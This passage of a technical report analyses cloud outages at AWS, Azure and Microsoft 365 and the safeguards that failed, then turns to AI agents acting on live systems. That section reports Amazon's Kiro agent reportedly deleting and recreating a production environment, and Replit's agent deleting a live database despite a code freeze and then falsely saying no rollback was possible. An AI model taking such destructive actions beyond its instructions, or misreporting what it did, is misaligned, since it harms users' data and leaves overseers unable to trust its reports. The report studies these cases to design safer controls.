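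The limit does little harm even when the health check is right. If 60 servers really have failed, removing them all leaves 30 good ones, which can answer only half of the requests. Removing only 30 leaves 30 good servers and 30 broken ones, so about half of the requests reach a broken server and fail. A health check that fails most of a service's servers is therefore a poor reason to remove them all, whether or not it is correct.

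This reasoning holds if a broken server merely fails to answer. If a server is showing customers each other's private data, it is better to remove it, however much capacity is lost. A limit on how fast servers are removed may therefore need an exception for certain faults, but a false alarm about one of those faults could still remove every server.

AWS also promised to limit new work in EC2's network system according to the length of its queue. Azure had a comparable problem in February 2026, after an automatic security task blocked access to files that new virtual machines need. The task was supposed to proceed region by region, but Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that it targeted the wrong storage accounts because of faulty data and that a defect in the health assessment let the change spread quickly.

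When engineers restored access to the files, the blocked tasks all resumed at once and overloaded the service that manages the identities of programs in the East US region. Other systems automatically retried their failed requests, and a safeguard redirected some of these to West US, which also became overloaded. Microsoft added servers twice, but the retries exceeded the new capacity. The service recovered only after engineers stopped all traffic to it and then let the traffic back gradually.

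### West US, July 2026: every device passed, but the region went offline

A rule that is safe for one action may be unsafe when applied to many at once. On 23 July 2026, Microsoft began repairing an optical device that connected a data centre in its West US region to the outside world. Before a repair, an automatic system identifies the devices the repair will affect and redirects traffic away from them. A safety check then confirms that at least one of two redundant paths will remain.

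Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review. A defect expanded the repair from one device to every optical device on the data centre's outside connections. The safety check approved the request because it examined each device separately. With 20 devices, for example, it would have found that traffic could avoid any one of them because the other 19 were still working, but the request was to isolate all 20 together.

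Messageware points out that the check also examined the faulty instructions produced by the automatic system, not the engineers' original request. Comparing the two would have shown that the request listed one device and the instructions listed a whole data centre's worth. Petri's *Microsoft*, which quotes the preliminary review, notes that traffic within the region generally continued but that traffic entering or leaving it was severely disrupted.

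Two more safeguards failed for reasons related to the same fault. The physical links still appeared healthy, so engineers did not at first connect the outage with the repair. The automatic rollback detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but it needed the connection that the repair had cut. According to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage*, the outage began at 14:44 UTC, and engineers did not start to reverse the change until 17:45. The reversal took 41 minutes, so engineers spent most of the time before the network returned finding the cause.

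### Testing for shared causes

To find shared causes before an outage, engineers can list what each safeguard depends on: the data it reads, the program it runs, the network it uses and when it takes its measurements. Any dependency shared by two safeguards could defeat both, so engineers can then break that dependency on purpose in a test environment.

| Shared cause | Where it occurred | A test that could reveal it |
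|---|---|---|
| Common data | Azure AD's release and rollback systems used the same deployment data. | Corrupt the data, then see whether the release stops at the right ring and whether rollback still works. |
| Common code | DynamoDB's three Enactors ran the same program. | Give every copy the same bad input and see whether any of them can still make repairs. |
| Out-of-date check | Enactor A wrote an old plan long after checking it. | Pause one copy between the check and the write while the others continue. |
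| Contaminated rollback target | Front Door's last known good copy included the bad data. | Load the saved copy on test servers with traffic, and wait until all delayed tasks have finished. |
| Common network | The West US rollback needed the connection that had failed. | Cut the connection and attempt a rollback. |

Pausing a program on purpose is a much more efficient way to find this kind of fault than waiting for a rare delay. In the DynamoDB example, 100,000 ordinary updates had a 1% chance of revealing the fault. A test that held Enactor A back until Enactor B was about to start its clean-up could reveal it in one attempt. But somebody has to suspect the weak point first, or a program has to try pauses at many points.

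There are too many combinations of changes and versions to test by hand. With ten kinds of customer change and two versions of the control system, a sequence of four changes can occur in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways. Microsoft has therefore added tests across versions and "fuzzing", in which a program generates large numbers of unusual or invalid settings. To catch the October bug, these tests would also have to run until the delayed clean-up had finished.

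A company can also measure how far its safeguards depend on one another. Suppose engineers plant 200 known faults in a trial environment with three checks, which miss 30%, 20% and 30% of them. If the checks are independent, about 3.6 faults should escape all three (200 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3). If 12 escape, the checks are probably not independent, because independent checks would let that many through in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The engineers can then examine what the 12 have in common. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that engineers think to plant, which probably would not have included the Front Door bug.

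A rollback needs its own test, including proof that it has reached every server. In April 2026, Azure's East US region had trouble with a recently updated network service, and engineers returned one zone to the last known good version. Within an hour, more than 99% of operations there were succeeding. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that the fault came back about six hours later because the rollback had not finished on some groups of servers. A health check had measured the zone as a whole. Counting the servers still running the faulty version would have exposed the problem much earlier.

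## Microsoft in autumn 2026: health checks that misjudged the system

After a health check misled Microsoft during the incomplete rollback in East US, the company had three larger outages between late September and mid-November 2026 in which automatic assessments of health were wrong. In one, network gateways passed a health check before they could carry traffic. In another, servers failed their health checks after losing contact with a database, and the restarts that followed made the problem worse. In November, a defect that had been present worldwide for more than three months without causing visible trouble took down most of the servers in front of Microsoft's email service. Microsoft attributes the outages to ordinary software faults, not AI, although one affected customers of an AI service.

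### Azure gateways, 30 September: healthy too early

An ExpressRoute gateway connects a company's own network to Azure. It runs as redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while Azure updates another. Each instance needs routes, which list the networks it can reach and the paths to them. After a restart, an instance fetches its routes and other settings from a control service shared by the whole region.

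Azure normally installs operating-system updates on its gateways in stages, but a temporary restriction had paused them for one group. Microsoft reports that when the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period. As the gateways restarted, they flooded the control services with requests for their settings. An earlier change had also made those services slower to process each request, and the combination overwhelmed them.

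A rough formula shows how two tolerable changes can do this:

share of capacity in use = requests per second × seconds per request / number of workers

Suppose a service has 20 workers, each a process that handles one request at a time, and receives 100 requests a second that take 0.1 seconds each. It uses 50% of its capacity. Slower code that takes 0.15 seconds per request raises this to 75%, and a 60% surge in requests with the old code raises it to 80%. With both, the service needs 120% of its capacity, and unanswered requests pile up by about 1,600 a minute. The slower code could easily have passed its own canary, because it causes no failures on an ordinary day.

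Problems began at 20:30 UTC and spread to at least 33 regions as the update rolled out. Customers of several networking services had intermittent failures when changing their settings. Some ExpressRoute customers lost their connection completely because the health check passed a restarted instance before it had its routes. The updater then restarted the other instance, and neither could fetch its routes from the overloaded control service.

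Suppose instance A restarts at minute 0, passes its check at minute 2 but doesn't receive its routes until minute 10. If the updater restarts instance B at minute 2, the customer has no connection for eight minutes. If the check waits for the routes, B carries the traffic until A can take over. If A never receives its routes, the updater does not restart B, and the customer stays connected. Such a check also slows the rollout when the control service is overloaded, because instances take longer to become ready. It would not prevent the overload if the updater had already restarted one instance of every gateway at once.

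Monitoring detected the lost connections at 20:43, and engineers paused further updates at 21:45. The affected gateways tried the control service for about 30 minutes without success, then loaded the last known good configuration from their own storage. They had reconnected by 22:36. This rollback worked because it depended on neither the overloaded service nor the network, unlike the rollbacks that failed in Azure AD in 2020 and in West US in July.

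The 30-minute wait was still harmful because a gateway without routes carries no traffic. A gateway could instead load its stored routes immediately and replace them when fresh ones arrive. Some stored routes may send traffic to the old location of a network that the customer has since moved, but few will be out of date if the gateway saves its configuration often.

The control services took longer to recover. Engineers shifted traffic and tried to add capacity, but this helped only temporarily. At 23:55 they identified the slower code as a cause. They began to roll it back at 01:15, checked the result in one region, and finished everywhere at 02:15. Microsoft expected paused updates to resume in stages from October 2026, but it did not expect to finish the stronger health checks until March 2027.

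### How a pause should end

A pause is a cooldown that stops changes without removing the need for them. While it lasts, a backlog builds up, and the time needed to clear it depends on how much faster the updater works than new updates arrive:

days to clear the backlog = waiting updates / (updates installed per day − new updates per day)

Suppose 50 gateways a day normally become due for an update. A ten-day pause leaves 500 waiting. If the updater then handles 75 a day, it clears the backlog in 20 days, or in ten days at 100 a day. If it updates the longest-waiting gateways first, the last of the original 500 waits about a week at the slower rate. Without a limit, all 500 may restart within an hour, and the shared control service receives ten days' worth of restarts at once.

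The end of a pause should therefore only allow updates to resume. The updater should take them from a queue at a limited rate, starting with a new canary. Health measurements from before the pause are out of date because other parts of the system have changed since. In the Azure outage, the control service had become slower, although Microsoft does not say whether that change came during the pause.

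A timer can also run out before the original problem has gone. Before resuming, the system can check that the shared services have spare capacity and that no related alarm is active. If either check fails, it should extend the pause and notify somebody, because gateways could go without security updates for months if nobody knew about the extension. The most urgent security fixes can go to the front of the queue, but they still need a rate limit, since a gateway puts the same load on the control service however important its update is.

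The same rule applies to any work that has been waiting, such as the blocked tasks in Azure's February outage or the changes coding agents prepare over a weekend.

### Sweden Central, 29 September: a restart loop

A day before the gateway outage, requests to Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to AI models through Microsoft's cloud, began to fail in the Sweden Central region. The fault lay in the software that looks up a customer's account settings for each request. That software, the backend service, reads the settings from a cache (a fast temporary store) or from a database. Other internal services keep caches of their own so that they seldom have to call it. Microsoft's timeline runs as follows:

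| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:38 | A planned release of an internal service begins and empties that service's caches during peak hours. |
| 10:00 | Traffic to the backend service reaches about 20 times its normal level. |
| 10:03 | Customers' requests begin to fail. |
| 10:17 | Monitoring detects the failures and alerts engineers. |
| 11:30 | Engineers find that servers cannot connect to the backend's cache and database. |
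| 13:55 | They confirm that the database is healthy. Attempts to adjust the number of servers bring little improvement. |
| 15:40 | They remove the remote connection from the health check, which stops the restarts. |
| 15:58 | The service has recovered. |
| 16:30 | Engineers trace the extra traffic to the 09:38 release. |

If a cache answers 95% of a service's lookups, the backend receives only 5%, so emptying the cache multiplies the backend's traffic by 20. Usually the cache soon fills up again and the surge ends. Here, the surge continued because two defects in how the internal service read its caches made most lookups bypass them.

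The extra traffic used up the servers' available network connections. Each server's health check required a connection to the database, so servers that could not open one failed the check, and an automatic system restarted them. The restarts did not free enough connections, and they left fewer servers running while the programs that depended on those servers kept retrying.

In a restart loop, the share of time that a server works is roughly:

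time before the check fails / (time before the check fails + time to restart)

If a server runs for one minute before failing its health check and takes three minutes to restart, it works 25% of the time, so twenty such servers do the work of five. If they had stayed up, some lookups would still have failed, but others could have used connections that were already open. Microsoft says the health check was the main reason the outage lasted so long. After engineers changed the check, the service recovered in 18 minutes, before they knew where the traffic came from.

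The number of failing servers could have shown that restarts were the wrong response. If each of 20 servers independently has a fault 1% of the time, the chance that at least ten are faulty together is less than one in 100 trillion. So if ten fail a check at once, they almost certainly share a cause, and restarting them one by one is unlikely to remove it. An automatic system can therefore stop all restarts and call an engineer when more than, say, a fifth of its servers fail at once.

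Better staging of the internal service's release could have prevented the surge. If the release had emptied the caches on 10% of that service's servers at a time, the backend would have received 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times its normal traffic, assuming the servers shared the work equally. Each group would then have needed time to refill its caches before the release moved to the next group. A health check on the internal service alone might still have passed, because the worst effects appeared in the backend. The pipeline would also have had to measure the services that the new version calls. Rolling back would also have been risky, since another deployment of the internal service could have emptied the caches again.

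### Running, ready and able to reach other systems

Both September outages came from using the answer to one question about health to decide another. The gateway updater needed to know whether an instance could carry traffic, and its check passed too early to tell it. The restart system in Sweden needed to know whether a process was stuck, and its check measured a connection to another machine. Separate checks avoid this confusion:

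| Check | What it tests | What should happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running, or "liveness" | The process answers a simple request that needs no other machine. | Restart the process. |
| Ready, or "readiness" | The process has the data and settings it needs for real work. | Send it no traffic and hold the rollout. |
| Dependency | The process can reach the database and other services it uses. | Raise an alarm and leave the process running. |

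A restart can repair a fault inside a process, such as a program that has frozen or used up its memory, but it cannot repair a database on another machine. A running check should therefore not contact one. The check should also be very simple. If a busy server takes six seconds to answer a complicated test and the limit is five, the automatic system will restart it while demand is high.

A readiness check should resemble real work as closely as possible. A gateway could send a test message through to the customer's network, and the online shop could calculate the delivery charge for a sample order. If an instance is not ready, the updater should wait before updating its partner. It should not restart the instance too soon, because loading settings from an overloaded service takes longer than usual. A server that needs five minutes to load its data will never become ready if the system restarts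 it after three. After a generous time limit, the pipeline can stop waiting and roll back the release.

Dependency checks should be used more sparingly, because one failed database can make them fail on every server. If the load balancer then stops sending traffic to all those servers, customers lose even the pages that don't need the database. Something similar happened with Amazon's load balancers in October 2025, when automatic responses to failed checks removed healthy servers. Readiness checks should therefore cover what a server needs to start work. For example, a gateway that already has its routes can keep carrying traffic when the control service fails.

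A failed dependency check should stop a release in one case, when servers running the new version cannot connect but those running the old version still can. This happens if, for example, the new version contains the wrong database password. The pipeline should then hold the rollout and return to the old version. If the old version's servers lose the connection too, the release is a less likely cause and a rollback may only add work, so the pipeline should raise the alarm without starting new changes or restarting anything. This comparison could not have shown whether the internal service's release in Sweden was at fault, because that release overloaded a service that both versions used.

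An alarm is a weak response in an unattended deployment. In Sweden, monitoring raised an alarm within 14 minutes of the first failures, but the outage continued for more than five hours after the alarm. Some protections can work without identifying which servers are healthy. A service can limit how many requests it accepts, answer from slightly old stored data, or make clients wait longer between retries. Microsoft is adding rate limits to the backend service in Sweden for this reason.

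Restarts also need limits, even with a sound running check. One simple design waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 minutes before successive attempts, then stops after the fifth and calls somebody. That allows five restarts in about half an hour, while a loop of one-minute runs and three-minute restarts would make about eight. Capping how many servers may restart at once keeps the rest available.

### Microsoft 365, 12 November: three months without a symptom

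Most connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a group of network gateway servers, which are separate from the Azure gateways that failed in September. In July 2026, Microsoft began to install a Windows fix made specifically for these servers. The fix contained a defect that did no visible harm until November. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) together give this timeline:

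| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft begins to install the fix. |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moves automatically to the gateway that carries Exchange Online. |
| 16:20 | Users begin to lose access to their mailboxes as US business hours reach their peak. |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of the gateway servers stop responding. |
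| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers begin to install an update that restores the earlier code. |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide. |
| 16:10 | The recorded impact ends after 23 hours and 50 minutes. |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved. |

The defect caused lock contention, in which processor cores have to wait because a lock lets only one of them at a time run a certain piece of code. On newer machines with more cores, the contention was worse and used up the processor and memory. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes Microsoft's admission that its load tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores."

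A simplified calculation shows why a harder test on the weaker machines might not have helped. Suppose each busy core needs the lock for 2% of its time. On a machine with 16 cores, total demand for the lock is at most 16 × 2% = 32% of the time. On a machine with 64 cores, demand reaches 100% when 50 cores, or 78% of them, are busy. Beyond that point, requests arrive faster than the lock can serve them.

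The same figures show how the defect could stay hidden. Suppose the larger servers are normally 60% busy at the daily peak. Taking 14% of them out of service would raise the load on the rest to 70%. Moving in Teams traffic equal to 15% of the existing load would alone raise it to 69%. Both changes together would raise it to 80%, which is over the limit. Microsoft had counted on having enough spare capacity for these conditions, and its final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), says the combination would normally have caused no disruption. But a server has less spare capacity than its expected limit suggests if a defect has lowered the real limit.

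Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the capacity shortage to an unrelated problem from the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If maintenance was the cause, a simple rule to return servers to service or postpone maintenance when traffic moves might have prevented the outage. The Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours before the failures began, which may have been enough time to do either.

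### Why the failure spread

When a gateway server stopped responding, the automatic traffic system sent its requests to servers that still worked. This is the right response to a single broken machine, but it is dangerous when the cause is overload, because removing each server increases the load on the rest. In the example, if a tenth of the remaining servers fail at 80% load, the load on the others rises to 89%, even further above the level at which they fail. All of them had the July fix, so the system could not send traffic to a version without the defect.

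Microsoft runs two gateway systems so that one can take over from the other. Teams and some other services could move away from the failing one, but Exchange Online could not, because of its size. Barriers between regions should also have contained the failure. According to Office Watch, they did not work, and the preliminary report did not explain why. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026), published after the final report, also lists "a failed containment system" among the causes. Redirected traffic and shared code explain how the failure spread from server to server, but not why it crossed those barriers.

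A gateway can limit this kind of spread by refusing some requests before it becomes overloaded. In the example, a limit of 75% on each server would have refused about one request in 15 at the start. That would have affected many users, but far fewer than lost access to their mailboxes when four-fifths of the servers stopped. The limit has to apply to redirected traffic too, or a failure elsewhere can still overload a healthy region.

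Restarting the servers did not end the outage because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned, and the automated recovery system could not handle so many failures at once. A running check that reported these servers as stuck would have been correct, so the problem lay in what followed the restart. Engineers eventually brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. An automatic system could similarly give a restarted server a small share of its usual traffic and increase that share as the server keeps up.

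Rollback was of little use because the change was so old. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that neither normal rollback nor feature flags (switches that turn individual functions on or off) could quickly reverse it. Returning fully to July's software would have discarded every improvement since then. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored only the affected code, and began installing it 15 hours after the outage started.

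Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) says Microsoft acknowledged in its final report that some messages never reached their recipients. Early coverage had reported that no email was lost.

### Creating the conditions instead of waiting for them

A bake time can reveal this kind of defect only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the wait. Suppose capacity is low on one day in 10, Teams traffic shifts on one day in 20, and traffic is heavy enough on five days in seven. If these events are independent, they coincide about once in 280 days. A four-day rollout has a 1.4% chance of including such a day. For a 95% chance, the company would have to wait about 837 days.

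A better statistical comparison between a canary and the old version would not have helped much in July either, because the two versions might have behaved almost identically at ordinary load.

Creating the conditions on purpose is much quicker. After an update, engineers can choose one live server of each hardware type and gradually send it more traffic until it slows down or reaches the load they expect it to handle. In the example, a server with 64 cores would begin to fail at 78%, and the test would stop the rollout within hours. If that server is one of 500, the test puts about 0.2% of users at risk, and the traffic system can quickly move them to another machine. The test also measures the server's real limit, which engineers need to know to decide how many servers they can safely take out for maintenance.

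Testing one server alone may miss a fault that appears only when many servers fail and their traffic moves elsewhere. To test for that, engineers have to take part of a region out of service while people are available to stop the experiment. They can start at a quiet hour, but the test must eventually reach busy-hour load, or it repeats the mistake of testing on hardware that is too weak.

For risky changes, a company can also keep a separate switch that can restore the old code months later. Such a switch might have saved Microsoft much of the 15 hours it took to begin installing the repair. But ten independent switches create 1,024 combinations of settings, and an untested switch can fail when it is needed, as Cloudflare's kill switch did in December 2025. It is therefore sensible to reserve long-lived switches for changes that affect every server, and to rehearse turning them off under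 heavy load.

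## Kiro, Replit and STRATUS: AI agents that act on live systems

In the outages at Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft, automatic systems mostly followed steps that engineers had programmed. An AI agent with access to a live system works out its own steps, so nobody has tested them beforehand. It may also carry them out directly, leaving no new version for a pipeline to release in stages or roll back.

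### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an interruption in one mainland China region affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records two conflicting accounts of the cause.

The first account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one source as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the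 agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes. The Financial Times's sources also described another interruption involving an AI tool.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told reporters that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer contacted it about the interruption, and that the claim of a second event at AWS is "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

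The two accounts of the December event are compatible on most points. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also describe broad permissions. An agent can delete an environment only if it tries to and its role allows it, so removing either condition would have prevented the interruption. Amazon has good reason to focus on the role, because a company can check a role in advance but cannot list every plan an agent might form. Its comparison with other tools is weaker, because an ordinary tool deletes an environment when somebody instructs it to, whereas an agent may decide to do so while working on something else. Amazon's statement contains no timeline, so it is unclear what the engineer approved or why recovery took so long.

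### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it in a 12-day experiment when it deleted a live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no further changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, which made a rollback impossible. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", in messages that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible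 explanation whether or not it is true.

The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, the data might have stayed lost even though a good copy existed. An unattended system should look for a copy in the backup system itself and test whether it loads, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. Masad also said Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent building software could not reach customers' data. It also improved its rollback system, promised a code freeze that the agent could not ignore, and developed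 a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### Safeguards that neither action passed through

Neither deletion had to pass an independent check before it took effect. Testing each deletion on a copy of the system would have shown that the live service needed what the agent was about to delete. As far as the public accounts show, neither agent staged its deletion by removing a small part and waiting for a health check, and neither system rolled back automatically. Lemkin had to start the recovery by hand, and Cost Explorer reportedly took 13 hours to return.

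Replit's cooldown was a freeze on changes, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disobeying such an instruction on each action, the chance that it breaks the freeze at least once in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A database set to reject all changes during the freeze would enforce it even if the agent disobeyed.

Amazon's release pipeline would have required a review and a deployment to one machine first, but an agent with direct access can bypass the pipeline, much as Cloudflare's configuration changes bypassed staged rollout in 2025.

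### What makes an action irreversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a system exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever made the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

By this test, deleting a database can be reversible, but sending an e-mail is not. Replit had a backup, which met the first requirement, and Lemkin could use it, which met the second. An e-mail fails the third requirement once it arrives, even if the sender's mailbox is later restored from a backup.

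Waghmare and Sufi use these ideas to sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0, for read-only actions, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders and any action the classifier does not recognise. Undoing an R1 action restores the original state exactly, and undoing an R2 action leaves a limited difference that the user accepts. Of the 536 tools in their draft list, 62% are in R0. Of the 203 that can change something, 57% are in R4.

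The classes are hard to assign. In a check of 148 tools, one of the two researchers, assisted by AI, agreed with the draft class for 75 and gave a higher class to 67. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it, both of which depend on where a company uses the tool.

Requiring approval before every R2, R3 or R4 action would also leave agents little to do unattended. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule, along with a guard against data leaks, to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. Together, the rule and guard would have required 1,904 approvals, about 1.6 per run. Only 119 runs succeeded without needing approval. Companies that want agents to work overnight therefore have to make more actions reversible or deny agents access to dangerous ones.

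### Permissions, delayed deletion and backups

Narrow permissions work even when an agent's judgement is wrong. Suppose a company's agents carry out 5,000 tasks a month, and in one task in 10,000 an agent wrongly decides to delete something live, which is one bad decision every two months. If only 1% of tasks run with a role that allows deletion, such a decision takes effect about once in 17 years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because wrong deletions are most likely in the tasks that need permission to delete.

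Google gives its agents identities separate from those of their developers and grants access only when a task needs it, according to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. An agent would therefore not automatically inherit an engineer's overly broad role. The agent must also be unable to change its own role, especially if it can edit its own code.

Delayed deletion hides data immediately but keeps it for a set time. If a company deletes 1% of its data each day and keeps the deleted data for a week, it needs about 7% more storage. A service that depends on the hidden data still fails at once, but engineers can restore the service by making the data visible again. This protection is lost if the agent can also permanently delete the hidden data.

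If one role can delete both the database and its backups, a single wrong command can destroy both, a common-cause failure. Backups also miss whatever changed since they were made, so if an online shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and backs up hourly, a deletion loses 500 orders on average. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a fresh snapshot before every destructive action, which avoids most of this loss. For irreversible actions on outside systems, such as sending e-mails, it recommends human approval.

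Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file removed both changes. In another test, removing a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later. A health check that compared the database with the snapshot would have passed, because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. It is safer to restore automatically only when nothing else has changed. A program can sometimes merge separate edits, but it should leave overlapping ones to a person.

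### Corrections written in advance

Some actions allow a correction but no exact return. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls them compensatable and gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification. Programmers can prepare such corrections before the work starts. In SagaLLM, a system described in *POLAR* (2026), each step of a plan has its own correction, and a failure makes the system run the corrections in reverse order. For an order at the online shop, the plan might be:

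| Step | Correction prepared in advance |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the item | Return it to stock |
| 2. Take the payment | Refund it |
| 3. Book the courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4. E-mail the customer | Send an apology |

If the courier booking fails, the system refunds the payment and then returns the item to stock, although the customer may wait several days for the money. The system sends the e-mail last because it can't be taken back. Engineers can also test prepared corrections in advance, whereas an agent that improvises one during a failure may make a second mistake.

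An agent also has to know whether an action happened before it can correct it. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees only an error, and trying again may charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models. The agents completed 84% of the trials when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the trials that they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate action in 53% of all trials.

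The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it tries again. A service that supports these keys does not repeat an action if it has already received the key. In the three of twelve tasks that used such services, the agents always recovered without duplicates. Across all twelve tasks, duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials because most of the other services ignored the keys. If an agent finds that a service doesn't support them, it should check the account or the order before it tries again.

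Saving a copy of the agent's progress does not solve this problem. *Atomix* (2026) compares two ways of recovering from faults. Irreversible effects leaked out in 200 of 500 trials when agents returned to a saved point and replayed their work, but in none when the system grouped their actions into transactions. At a low fault rate, agents completed about the same share of tasks with either method, so a benchmark that measured only completed tasks would have missed the difference.

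### STRATUS: undoing a failed repair before trying another

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses four agents to repair cloud services. One detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. The first two have read-only access. A fixed program decides which agent runs next.

STRATUS measures how bad a failure is with a weighted sum:

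severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy servers

A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each attempted repair then follows these steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the changes if the figure is no higher than before.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan. It may retry up to nine times.

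In one example from Chen and colleagues, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade but ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, the agent installs a bad version and severity climbs to 30. STRATUS undoes the attempt, and severity returns to 15. Since no completed attempt can leave severity higher than before, no series of attempts can either. The researchers call this rule transactional no-regression.

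The rule applies only between attempts. Customers still experience the peak severity of 22 or 30 during an attempt, and any irreversible loss that occurs then remains afterwards. The rule also lets a reduction in one kind of harm offset an increase in another. If an alert has a weight of 1 and an unhealthy server a weight of 2, a repair that clears three alerts and breaks one server lowers the severity by 1, so STRATUS keeps it. A fault that the formula does not measure, such as the shop's wrong delivery charge, adds nothing to the severity.

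### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS uses a lock to ensure this for its own agents.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands.

The limit on commands is easy to enforce. Chen and colleagues chose 20 after testing several limits across all their tasks. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the success rate rose from 0% with a limit of three steps to about 54% with a limit of ten, and changed little beyond 15.

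To make undo dependable, STRATUS refuses actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. It also forbids deleting a namespace, which is a group of related resources in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers. Deleting a namespace is close to what Kiro reportedly did. Where possible, the agent first simulates a command to see its effect.

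The lock is less reassuring on a real service, because engineers, release pipelines and other automatic systems may change things at the same time. The proof also assumes that restoring the earlier settings restores the earlier severity. If traffic doubles during a failed repair, STRATUS could undo its own changes correctly and still leave the service worse off than at the start, because the old settings may now produce many more errors.

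### Success with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which deliberately break simulated cloud services. With GPT-4o, the shares of repair problems solved were:

| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
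| STRATUS with one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems when it undid failed repairs before retrying, and three when it retried without undoing them. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair often left the system in a worse state, so the next attempt was unlikely to succeed. Undoing repairs also took time, as STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the best other agent.

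Removing undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, the agent could clear the artificial fault by restarting the affected programs, which rarely required undoing anything. A wrong setting in a real service would usually remain after a restart. The 50% result therefore probably overstates how well STRATUS would repair real failures, and it is weak evidence of how useful undo is.

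The evidence for undo thus comes mainly from 13 problems. The 69.2% is also the best result from five settings of the model's randomness. The other four gave between 33% and 56%, still above the 23% without undo. Undo probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

### What undo could not cover

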